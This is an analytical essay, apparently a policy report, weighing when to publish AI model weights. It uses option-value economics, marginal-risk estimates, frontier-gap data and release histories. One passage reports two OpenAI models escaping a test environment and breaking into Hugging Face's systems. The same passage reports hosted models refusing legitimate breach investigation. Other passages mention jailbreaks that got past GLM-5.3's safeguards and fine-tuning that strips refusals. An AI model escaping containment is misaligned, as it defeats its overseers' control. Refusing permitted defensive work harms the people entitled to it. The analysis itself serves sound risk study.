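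Publishing weights doesn't fit this last case well, because a developer can't publish to only two-fifths of the world. Hosted access is much closer to Gans's reversible case. Learning by doing is therefore a good reason to offer hosted access early, but a weaker reason to publish weights.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to install AI systems. In Tewari's model, a company can deploy a system fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. The pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth the pilot's cost. By the same reasoning, a developer that offers hosted access but never studies how people use the model gains little from the year.

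Hosted access doesn't show, however, what happens when outsiders fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and combine it with other tools. A developer can test some of this privately, as the EleutherAI team did when it attacked its own filtered models, but it can't easily reproduce what thousands of people would try over several years, or how society would adapt. Gans gives an example from education, where AI may make assessment harder and discourage students at first but later give them new, personal ways to learn, so a short study would find only the harm.

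If publication were the only way to discover the danger, waiting in the base example would be worth nothing and publishing now would be better by 10. The developer would then learn whether the model was dangerous only after it could no longer recall it, but that knowledge might still help defenders prepare. If defenders learned enough from the published model to cut the loss from 100 to 60, publishing now would be worth 18, more than a year's wait with perfect tests. This assumes that defenders can act before attackers have done most of the damage. Commey models the two groups separately so that their delays can differ.

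A developer can also learn from a similar model that somebody else has published, without creating any risk itself. But if every developer waited for the others to publish first, none of them would learn anything this way.

### Whether the later choice will still be worth having

Tewari cites earlier management research that warns against treating every sequence of decisions as an option. A sequence counts as one only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision to make when the time comes. A developer that withholds its weights keeps the file but may lose the will or the freedom to publish it. If there is only a 50% chance that it will publish a safe model after the year, waiting is worth 8 and publishing now is better.

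In the base example, the doubt is resolved after a year. In practice, a new worry may replace the old one, and the developer could postpone again each time. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analyses a case in which the uncertainty never ends. Society can pay a large, unrecoverable sum to stop a pollutant whose damage keeps changing unpredictably. It should still act once the damage reaches a certain multiple of the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would recommend action. The multiple grows with the uncertainty. If the damage fluctuates by about 20% a year with no trend, and the discount rate is 4%, the multiple is 2.

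The exact figure doesn't carry over to AI models, but the general result does. Permanent uncertainty raises the standard an irreversible act has to meet, but only by a limited amount. A developer that refuses to publish weights until no doubt remains is applying a much stricter rule than the theory supports.

Delay can also reduce the value of what the developer eventually publishes. By the time the weights appear, for example, users may have committed themselves to a few closed suppliers. Any such loss would be in addition to the 10 lost in the first year, which the calculation already includes. If openness after a year's delay is worth less than 12.5, rather than the assumed 20, waiting is no longer the better choice. Delay might also cause some losses whether or not the developer eventually publishes, and waiting remains the better choice if these average less than 6.

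### When both choices have irreversible effects

In Arrow and Fisher's forest example, only one of the two choices is irreversible. Environmental economists soon had to deal with harder cases, in which preventing the damage is also partly irreversible. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the pollution proves harmless. Pindyck argues that such unrecoverable spending is a reason to delay a policy, while irreversible damage is a reason to adopt it early.

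Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which a small change in how fast a pollutant disappears determines whether it is better to wait or act now. A policy to stop the pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year, and after ten years society will learn whether the figure will be $10 or $30 from then on. On a standard calculation, the policy is worth adopting now because its benefits of $2.5 billion exceed its cost. Yet waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage is high, is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the policy at once is better by $162 million.

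Both versions of the example involve irreversible damage and irreversible spending, so the answer depends on how large and how lasting each is. Charles Kolstad found the same in an earlier model, which Pindyck summarises. In that model, if only the pollution is permanent, society should emit less at the start when it expects to learn quickly. If society also can't recover part of the cost of cutting emissions, expecting to learn quickly could justify either higher or lower early emissions.

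The decision to release model weights is harder if withholding them also has lasting effects, such as a concentration of control. In that case, an argument based only on the permanence of publication is incomplete.

The precautionary principle, which has influenced environmental law for decades, has the same difficulty. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein draws on option theory for a narrower version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible harm of unknown size, they should be willing to pay extra to keep the ability to prevent it later. How much extra depends on the case. In the base example, society gives up 10 in benefits to keep that ability, and it should not give up more than 16.

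Sunstein also explains why irreversibility on its own is a poor guide. Time runs in one direction, so every act is irreversible in some sense. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil during those years. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it doesn't justify special precautions, because the harm has to be serious as well as lasting. Precautions can also cause lasting harm, which is why Sunstein writes that "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." For example, a country that burns less coal may rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own risk of lasting harm.

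In another essay, Sunstein argues that a rule of taking precautions against every risk would paralyse anyone who followed it, "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Applied to model weights, such a rule would forbid both publishing, because the model might help someone make a weapon, and withholding, because the model might have helped someone defend against one.

The two sides need not balance. On climate change, Sunstein believes that the irreversible losses from warming justify the irreversible cost of cutting emissions faster. Someone could make the same argument for withholding a model that might help cause a pandemic, even if withholding it led to large and lasting losses. But that judgement depends on the size of both losses, so it needs evidence about each.

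A further objection to the whole method, which Sunstein takes from environmental ethics, is that no amount of money can replace some losses. People often mean this when they call the extinction of a species irreversible. The base example puts deaths from an attack on the same scale as savings on software, and some readers will reject that. Sunstein answers that such losses are different in kind but not infinitely valuable. A decision-maker who accepts this should describe the deaths and the savings separately, but will still have to make the choice.

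### When the developer's best choice is not society's

The calculation so far has covered benefits and harms to everyone, but the decision usually belongs to a company. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models how a company that cares only about profit would decide. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. The company's language model is better than the best open one. In each period, the company either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed until the next period.

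If the company opens the model, it loses the fees that other businesses would have paid to use it. In return, outsiders improve the model, which makes the company's own products more profitable. If it keeps the model closed, it collects the fees and can choose again later:

Value of staying closed = this period's profit + discounted value of the better choice next period

The right to open later is thus part of the value of staying closed, just as the right to log later is part of the value of keeping the forest. But Habibi's company waits because fees are high while its model is far ahead, not to find out whether the model is dangerous. Misuse doesn't affect its profits, and no test result could change its decision. The company therefore opens its model if its lead over the best open model is below a threshold, and otherwise keeps it closed.

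Habibi's data on past releases fit this pattern. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best open one, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Company size also matters. A small company has few products that would gain from a better model, so it prefers the fees. A very large company can improve its model without much outside help. Companies in between have the most to gain from opening their models.

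When a company has a large lead, its model is also most likely to have a dangerous ability that no open model has. The company therefore often has both safety and profit reasons to withhold the weights, and an outsider can't tell from the decision alone which reason led to it. In Habibi's model, a company with a large lead also profits if the open community becomes less effective, so it has a reason to support rules that slow its open rivals. Its safety arguments may still be right, but it is reasonable to ask which test results would lead it to publish.

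A company may also withhold too much because other people receive many of the benefits of openness. After Meta opened its LLaMA model in February 2023, Habibi found that language-model researchers' contributions on the software site GitHub rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the period and the method, though he cautions against a strong causal reading. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) defines social welfare as the profits of two developers and of a business that uses their models, plus the gains to consumers. In one worked case, welfare is about 60 when the leading developer chooses how open to be and about 194 when a rule requires full openness. These totals exclude harm from misuse, so the case shows how large the benefits of openness could be, but not whether such a rule would be wise.

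Companies can also make the opposite mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does. Suppose the developer in the base example receives 30% of the benefits of openness but would bear only 5 of the loss of 100. Publishing now is worth 8 to the developer and waiting is worth 5. Even if it waited and the tests showed the model was dangerous, it would still publish, because its remaining benefits of 6 exceed the 5 it would bear. A developer with a profitable hosted service might instead withhold a model that its own tests had shown to be safe. Society would then have given up the first year's benefits for test results that the developer didn't act on.

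## Judging whether the danger fades as stronger models appear

In the base example, a dangerous release counts as a loss of 100, whatever happens in AI afterwards. Many supporters of open weights would object that the danger is temporary even though the release is permanent, because a model that looks alarming this year may look weak in two years.

People who say that a released model becomes less dangerous as stronger models appear can mean three things. They may mean that attackers will drop the old model for a better one, which calls for evidence about which models people actually misuse. They may mean that defenders will use stronger models to fix the weaknesses the old one could exploit, which depends on how quickly they can act on what those models find. Or they may mean that a rival would soon have published something comparable anyway, which depends on what other developers would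 have published, and when.

The arrival of stronger models does little by itself to reduce the danger from an old one. If attackers switch to a new model because it does the job better, the danger has moved to that model and probably grown. Some attackers keep using the old model because it still does what they need. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, stayed popular long after versions with better safeguards had appeared. An old model becomes less harmful with age only if defences improve, and its release matters less only if people already had a substitute or would soon have had one.

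### What one release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. Estimating it means comparing the world with the release to the world without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for making this comparison. DeepSeek's withdrawn policy of December 2026 also relied on such a comparison.

The Firefox browser's code is public, so a security fix can appear in the code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

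| Step | In the Firefox case |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals use an open model to attack people who have not yet received a fix |
| Estimate the existing risk | Skilled attackers could already study published fixes by hand |
| List the existing defences | Automatic updates limit the time available |
| Find evidence of what the open model adds | A working attack costs about $1,000 |
| Judge how easily defenders can respond | Firefox's makers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them |
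| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Real attackers may do better or worse than a controlled test |

The $1,000 is the cost of an attack with the model. The marginal risk depends on how much more the same attack would have cost with a hired expert, an older open model or a closed one, so the fourth step is incomplete without that comparison.

Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searching for software flaws to be low, because earlier tools had already brought that danger and defenders had coped. They added that the risk would change as models and defences did. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model could build complete attacks on its own.

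The answer can also depend on which existing models go into the comparison. Five months before GLM-5.3, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with the same ability, but gave it only to selected defenders. In simulated tests, Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. So although GLM-5.3 added little to what AI could do, it added a good deal to what criminals could use. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison of safeguards deserves some caution, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

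### How acceptable steps add up

Risk can accumulate in the way Bengio and colleagues warned about. Suppose a government allows any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than one percentage point over its level with existing models. If the chance starts at 2%, ten releases that each add a full point would raise it to 12%. Every release would pass, because each would be compared with a baseline that includes the ones before it. Nobody can recall the weights, so the baseline would not come down unless defences improved.

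Open models improved at hacking fairly gradually during 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July. On a separate test of building attacks from known flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. By September, GLM-5.3 was building complete attacks. Each of these models can look like a moderate advance over the one before it, but GLM-5.3 was a large advance over what anyone could download at the start of the year.

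The increases in risk from each release need not add up, however. Defenders may improve between releases, and two models with the same ability give attackers little more than one does. The total risk therefore depends much more on how strong the best open model is than on how many open models there are, and it could still grow as the best one gets stronger.

A regulator could fix the baseline at a certain date or set a ceiling on total risk. A fixed baseline would eventually block models that add no risk because better ones are already in circulation. A ceiling requires someone who can measure the total risk and block releases by any developer, including those abroad. A single developer can at least report how its model's risk compares with that of today's best open model and the best one from two years ago. If the risk is much higher than it was two years ago but only slightly higher than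 today's, the developer is contributing to a large cumulative increase even though its own release adds little.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The frontier gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It is a rough guide to how soon somebody will publish a substitute for a leading closed model.

Most estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on the research group's own general index and on narrower tests, including one with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading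 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* apply the method to hacking. CAISI (2026) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five subjects.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models have doubled that length every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

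| Source | What it compares | Date (2026) | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December | 3 months; 6 for US open models |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning from photographs | September | About 7 months |
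| CAISI | Five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | May | About 8 months |

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. The gap has narrowed in hacking, where UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But on Epoch AI's general index, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which is faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a trend fitted to a handful of releases is weak evidence that they will.

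### Why the estimates differ so much

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about two months behind the best closed models. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that outsiders could not train on, estimated that it was eight months behind. The model does well on the tests that both suites include. It scored 90% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

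*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern more widely. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 on private ones. Part of the larger gap may come from testers running open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them well.

The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows daily and drops at each major release, so open models look closer than usual on release day and further behind than usual just before the next release.

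A model's ability varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at designing web pages. A week later the British and American institutes published their tests of its hacking ability. The best closed models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. *On Kimi K3*, an assessment from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, put the model at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

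The two-year estimate measures a different gap, in the resources for making models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Chinese developers can be two years behind in computing power but only a few months behind in published models if they use their computers more efficiently or learn from American models' outputs.

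Months are also an awkward unit, because progress in a month varies. CAISI estimates each model's ability with a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's ability scale, a model's odds of solving a task roughly triple with every 200 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were more than twelve times as high. Two models eight months apart can evidently differ greatly in what they can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a benchmark no longer separates models once most of them can pass it, so a gap can appear to close on a fixed set of tests when newer tests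 would show that it is still open.

Nearly all these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, and in that case the true gap is wider.

Open models' lag in the dangerous ability matters most for a release decision, and it can close suddenly. In July, UK AISI cautioned that its lag figure of 4 to 7 months could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By the end of September, GLM-5.3 had largely repeated it.

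### Whether a rival would have published anyway

A short gap suggests that withholding a leading model postpones a danger by months, but doesn't prove it, because the gap depends partly on what the leaders do.

According to a report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones. Anthropic holds that this extraction, known as distillation, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If this is right, a rival's open model depends on how freely the leading developer sells hosted access and how well it detects copying. An open release would also speed up the development of later models. Outsiders have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, according to Cheung and Wang. A developer therefore cannot fairly excuse a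 release by pointing to later models that its own weights made possible.

The supply of substitutes could also shrink. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and action against distillation. The Chinese government might also restrict publication. Cheung and Wang describe growing support in Beijing for a tiered system under which basic models stay open, frontier models go through a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in the country. This was still a proposal in August 2026, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to resist it. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese firm, so the company has to publish weights to enter that market. But Alibaba has kept one of its strongest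 models closed, and ByteDance has done the same with its Doubao models.

The argument that "someone else would have done it" is therefore a forecast about what a few companies and one or two governments will do. The past two years support that forecast well for general ability. It is weaker for abilities that those governments come to regard as dangerous, which are the ones where developers most want to use the argument as an excuse.

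### Harms that depend on who is stronger

Stronger models make an old one safer only if the harm depends on the attacker's ability relative to the defender's. For example, a filter that runs on a newer model should catch most of the fraudulent email an older model writes, so the old model loses its value to the fraudster even though its output hasn't changed. Other harms depend on an absolute level of ability. A model that can produce a convincing abusive image of a real child will always be able to do so, and later models don't make the image less harmful.

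Much of hacking belongs in the first group. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the software's owner fixes it, and both sides can use AI to search for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

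After someone finds a flaw, though, somebody still has to write the fix, deliver it and get people to install it. The Firefox test exploited the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, for a browser with over 200 million users. Defenders with a better model won't shorten that gap unless they also change how they deliver updates. In the Next Web article, Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The danger from an old hacking model should fade quickly for a browser that updates itself, slowly for a hospital with equipment that nobody dares to update, and perhaps not at all for software that no longer receives updates.

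Relative strength also matters between states. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's best models changes little for Chinese security, because most people lack the computers to run them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough computers, already has stronger models. This argument works for attacks that need a model running at scale for months, but it fails when a single set of instructions would be enough to do the damage, since a model can produce those with very little computing power.

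### Why biology may be different

Amodei's main example of a harm that stronger models will not cancel is an engineered pandemic. He fears that capable models could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly. But he calls defence "a multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply vaccines against Covid-19. Even if a defender's model designed a perfect vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, make hundreds of millions of doses and deliver them while the disease spread.

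The best reply is that the attacker has to work in the physical world too. To make a virus from written instructions, someone must obtain genetic material, assemble it, grow the virus, keep it infectious and find a way to spread it. Much of this takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genomes of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones, and many already do. If every supplier screened reliably, the materials would no longer be as widely available as Amodei's scenario requires. Some defences can also be ready before an outbreak instead of taking years once it begins. Governments can improve ventilation, stock good masks and routinely test sewage, all of which work against many diseases, including new ones.

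These barriers are a reason to think such an attack is much less likely than a model knowing the relevant biology, but they are a weaker reason to expect the danger to fade. Screening has gaps because not every supplier does it and small machines for making DNA are spreading. A stronger model might help someone disguise an order or work out why an experiment failed. The barriers also have to hold for as long as anyone keeps the weights. A government that wants to rely on screening would do better to make it work before the release than to promise it for later.

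*Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers another reply, based on past attacks. The median death toll is zero among the incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by people outside governments, and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. The essay argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react drastically to the first small success. It concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that no small attack may come in time to serve as a warning.

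A government that panicked after a small attack could ban new releases, but the published weights used in the attack would still be in circulation. If those weights could also support a far worse attack, the warning would have come too late. The essay makes a reasonable case against banning all open weights today, but it gives a developer much less reason to release a particular model that might already be capable of the worse attack.

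### How an old model can become more dangerous

A released model's danger can change as the world around it changes. It can also grow because people keep finding better ways to use the model, even though the original file stays the same.

In one chemistry study, stronger closed models made older open-weight models more dangerous. Researchers trained four open-weight models on chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger closed model, and measured how much of the gap with Claude each one made up. All four improved on both of the study's measures, and about a thousand examples were enough. Training on textbooks or on the open models' own chemistry text did not produce consistent gains. When newer closed models supplied the answers, the same open models improved further, including at tasks related to chemical weapons, without the attackers needing any new ideas.

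New training methods can have the same effect. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, users had no cheap way to teach it to reason through a problem at length. By February 2025 they could do so cheaply with a public set of about a thousand worked examples. This added little risk, because DeepSeek had just published R1, an open model that already reasoned well. Without such a substitute, the most capable open reasoning model might have been one whose safety tests were done before the method existed.

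Cheaper computing also helps attackers, because they can try more often. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts, and a 90% chance in 22. Ten trials is a small sample, and the simulated network had no active defenders to notice repeated failures. Still, a low success rate at release is less reassuring when people can download the model and run it as often as they can afford.

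Tests before release therefore tend to give a lower bound on a model's abilities. UK AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested and probably understated their abilities slightly. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, argues that abilities nobody has yet drawn out make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem, though it adds that the drawbacks need not outweigh the benefits.

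This growth has limits. Better tools usually work on newer open models too, so an attacker who has a newer model gains little by improving an old one. Old models matter most when new open releases stop, for example because governments restrict them. A ban on future releases would therefore give attackers more reason to use and improve the best models already in circulation.

### How fading danger changes the example

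In the base example, waiting is worth 16, but publishing immediately becomes preferable to waiting once better defences reduce the loss from a dangerous release to below 70.

Whether the loss falls that far depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose a dangerous model would do 20 units of damage a year for five years, which gives the original loss of 100. If defences end the damage after three years, the loss is 60 and publishing now is worth 18. If they take four years, the loss is 80 and publishing now is worth 14. If all the damage comes from one attack in the first year, later defences do not reduce it.

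A rival affects the value of waiting instead. Suppose there is a chance q that somebody else publishes an equally capable open model once the first year is over. If the model is dangerous, the rival's release brings the loss of 100 and the later benefits of 20, a net loss of 80, even though the developer withheld its own weights. If the model is safe, the developer publishes anyway and the rival adds nothing. Waiting is then worth:

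0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 × q = 16 − 16q

| Chance of an equal rival after year one | Value of waiting | Value of publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 10 |
| 25% | 12 | 10 |
| 37.5% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 4 | 10 |

Waiting is the worse choice if the chance is above 37.5%. A frontier gap of three to eight months suggests that, for general ability, the true chance is often above this threshold. The threshold is higher for unlikely but enormous harms, reaching 49% when the chance of danger is 2% and the loss is 1,000.

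This calculation assumes that the rival's model would do as much damage in a year's time as the developer's would do now, so delay alone achieves nothing. If defenders use the year to reduce the loss from 100 to 70, waiting is better until the rival's chance of publishing reaches 60%. If they halve the loss, waiting is at least as good as publishing now, even when the rival is certain to publish. A developer that expects to lose its lead within a year can therefore still have a good reason to wait, if defenders know what is coming and can use the time to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release suggests that defenders can do a good deal to prepare for hacking. A year would help much less against a pandemic unless governments used it to build physical defences.

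The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two developers hold equally capable models, and each thinks the other is more than 37.5% likely to publish. Each then has a reason to publish at once, and the outcome is worth 10, compared with 16 if both had waited for the test results and acted on them.

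## Counting the lasting costs of keeping weights closed

Waiting is worth 16 in the base example only if the developer publishes its model once tests have shown that it is safe. The developer could publish later, but it may lose interest or find that staying closed is more profitable, and society then loses all the benefits of openness. Withholding can also do harm that later publication doesn't repair, if research comes too late to be useful or customers have already committed to a few suppliers. Releasing and withholding are then both partly irreversible, as in the pollution cases where nobody can recover the cost of the clean-up.

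### What became of models that developers withheld

The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full-size model because it feared misuse. It published four versions that year, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between versions left time to study the risks and benefits.

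In November OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full version's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. It went ahead even though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also considered its own detector, which identified about 95% of the full version's output, not accurate enough to rely on alone.

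OpenAI kept to its plan and learned something from nine months of waiting. But in August it reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by then Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. By November other developers had released larger models. The late release still had some value for researchers who study the inner workings of language models. They used GPT-2 for years because it is small and free to download, but it was much less useful to a business that wanted the best available text generator.

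OpenAI then kept its later GPT models closed. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the two gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI built these new models for publication and gave them much the same final training as its closed o4-mini model, but it did not publish o4-mini or GPT-4. So gpt-oss is evidence that a company can return to publishing weights, but not that it will publish the models it has withheld.

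Elon Musk's xAI has tended to publish models after replacing them. It opened Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5, its top model of 2024, in August 2025. The licence forbids using the weights to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Six months later, in February 2026, he confirmed the plan with a one-word reply on X, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

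Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, first released in February 2023, but later began to mix open and closed releases. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) noted that only selected partners could build on it, which made it more proprietary than rivals' paid models, though Meta hoped to open later versions. Version 1.2, released on 5 August, was also closed. Five days later Meta promised to publish its weights, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). Meta published them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training. By then it had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

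| Model | First announced | Weights published | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | November 2019 | Other developers had released larger models |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | xAI had moved on to newer versions |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | October 2026 | Meta had a stronger closed model |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | xAI had moved on to newer versions |
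| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Still closed in August 2025 | Better open models were available |

Muse Spark 1.2 is the best example of a withheld model whose weights came out while they still mattered. Meta released them after ten weeks, when it could still title its announcement *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

These few cases can't give a reliable rate, and they probably overstate how often developers open their models, because journalists write about models that somebody has promised to open. Nolan points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. If all of those count, the share that developers later opened is far below the 62.5% that the base example requires. Danger is a poor explanation for why most of these models stay closed. Anyone can now download models much more capable than GPT-4, so publishing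 it would add little risk. A developer may have other reasons to keep an old model closed. For instance, the weights may reveal something about how it builds its current models, or preparing them for release may earn it nothing.

The best comparison for a developer waiting for a safety test may be companies that announced a release plan in advance. OpenAI and Meta carried out their plans within months, but xAI had still not published Grok 3 when the six months Musk had given were up. Competition also seems to matter. heise online saw gpt-oss as a response to Chinese open models, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the same reason for Meta's return to open models. If so, a decision to withhold weights is easiest to reverse when other developers are releasing theirs.

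### Research that needs the weights

Outside researchers can learn a good deal by asking a hosted model questions, but some studies require changing the model or looking inside it.

| What researchers want to find out | Access they need |
|---|---|
| How convincing people find the output | Hosted access |
| Whether answers are biased or unsafe | Usually hosted access |
| What fine-tuning can add or remove | Weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service that allows the test |
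| How the model works internally | Weights, or special access to its internal values |
| Whether an old result holds up on the same model | Weights, or a promise to keep the old version running |

Special access can replace publication for a few teams. In 2019 OpenAI let four research organisations study the full GPT-2 before its release, under a non-commercial agreement. Two were Cornell and Middlebury. Of the others, the University of Oregon designed tests for bias, and the University of Texas examined how well detectors work on fine-tuned versions of the model.

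The drawback is that a developer has to think of the research, or at least approve it. Nobody had to apply to use the smaller versions of GPT-2, and within months a code-completion tool, DeepTabNine, was running on one. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 38,000 from the French company Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Most of these probably matter little, but no application process could have picked out the useful ones beforehand.

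Hosted models can also refuse people who have good reasons to use them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help them investigate, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between reconstructing an attack and launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the staff then used a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. Published weights are only one way to get a capable model without those refusals. Anthropic, for instance, had given selected defenders Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, but a company has to be selected before it is attacked for this to help.

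A fairly small open model may be enough for much of this work. There is little evidence on how much outside safety research uses the largest open models. The best available is a set of impressions, now more than a year old, from the comments on Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). One commenter had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, then among the largest open models, and had found very little. According to this commenter, researchers were mostly using models with 8 billion or 32 billion weights. Another replied that people also used a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would move on to bigger ones.

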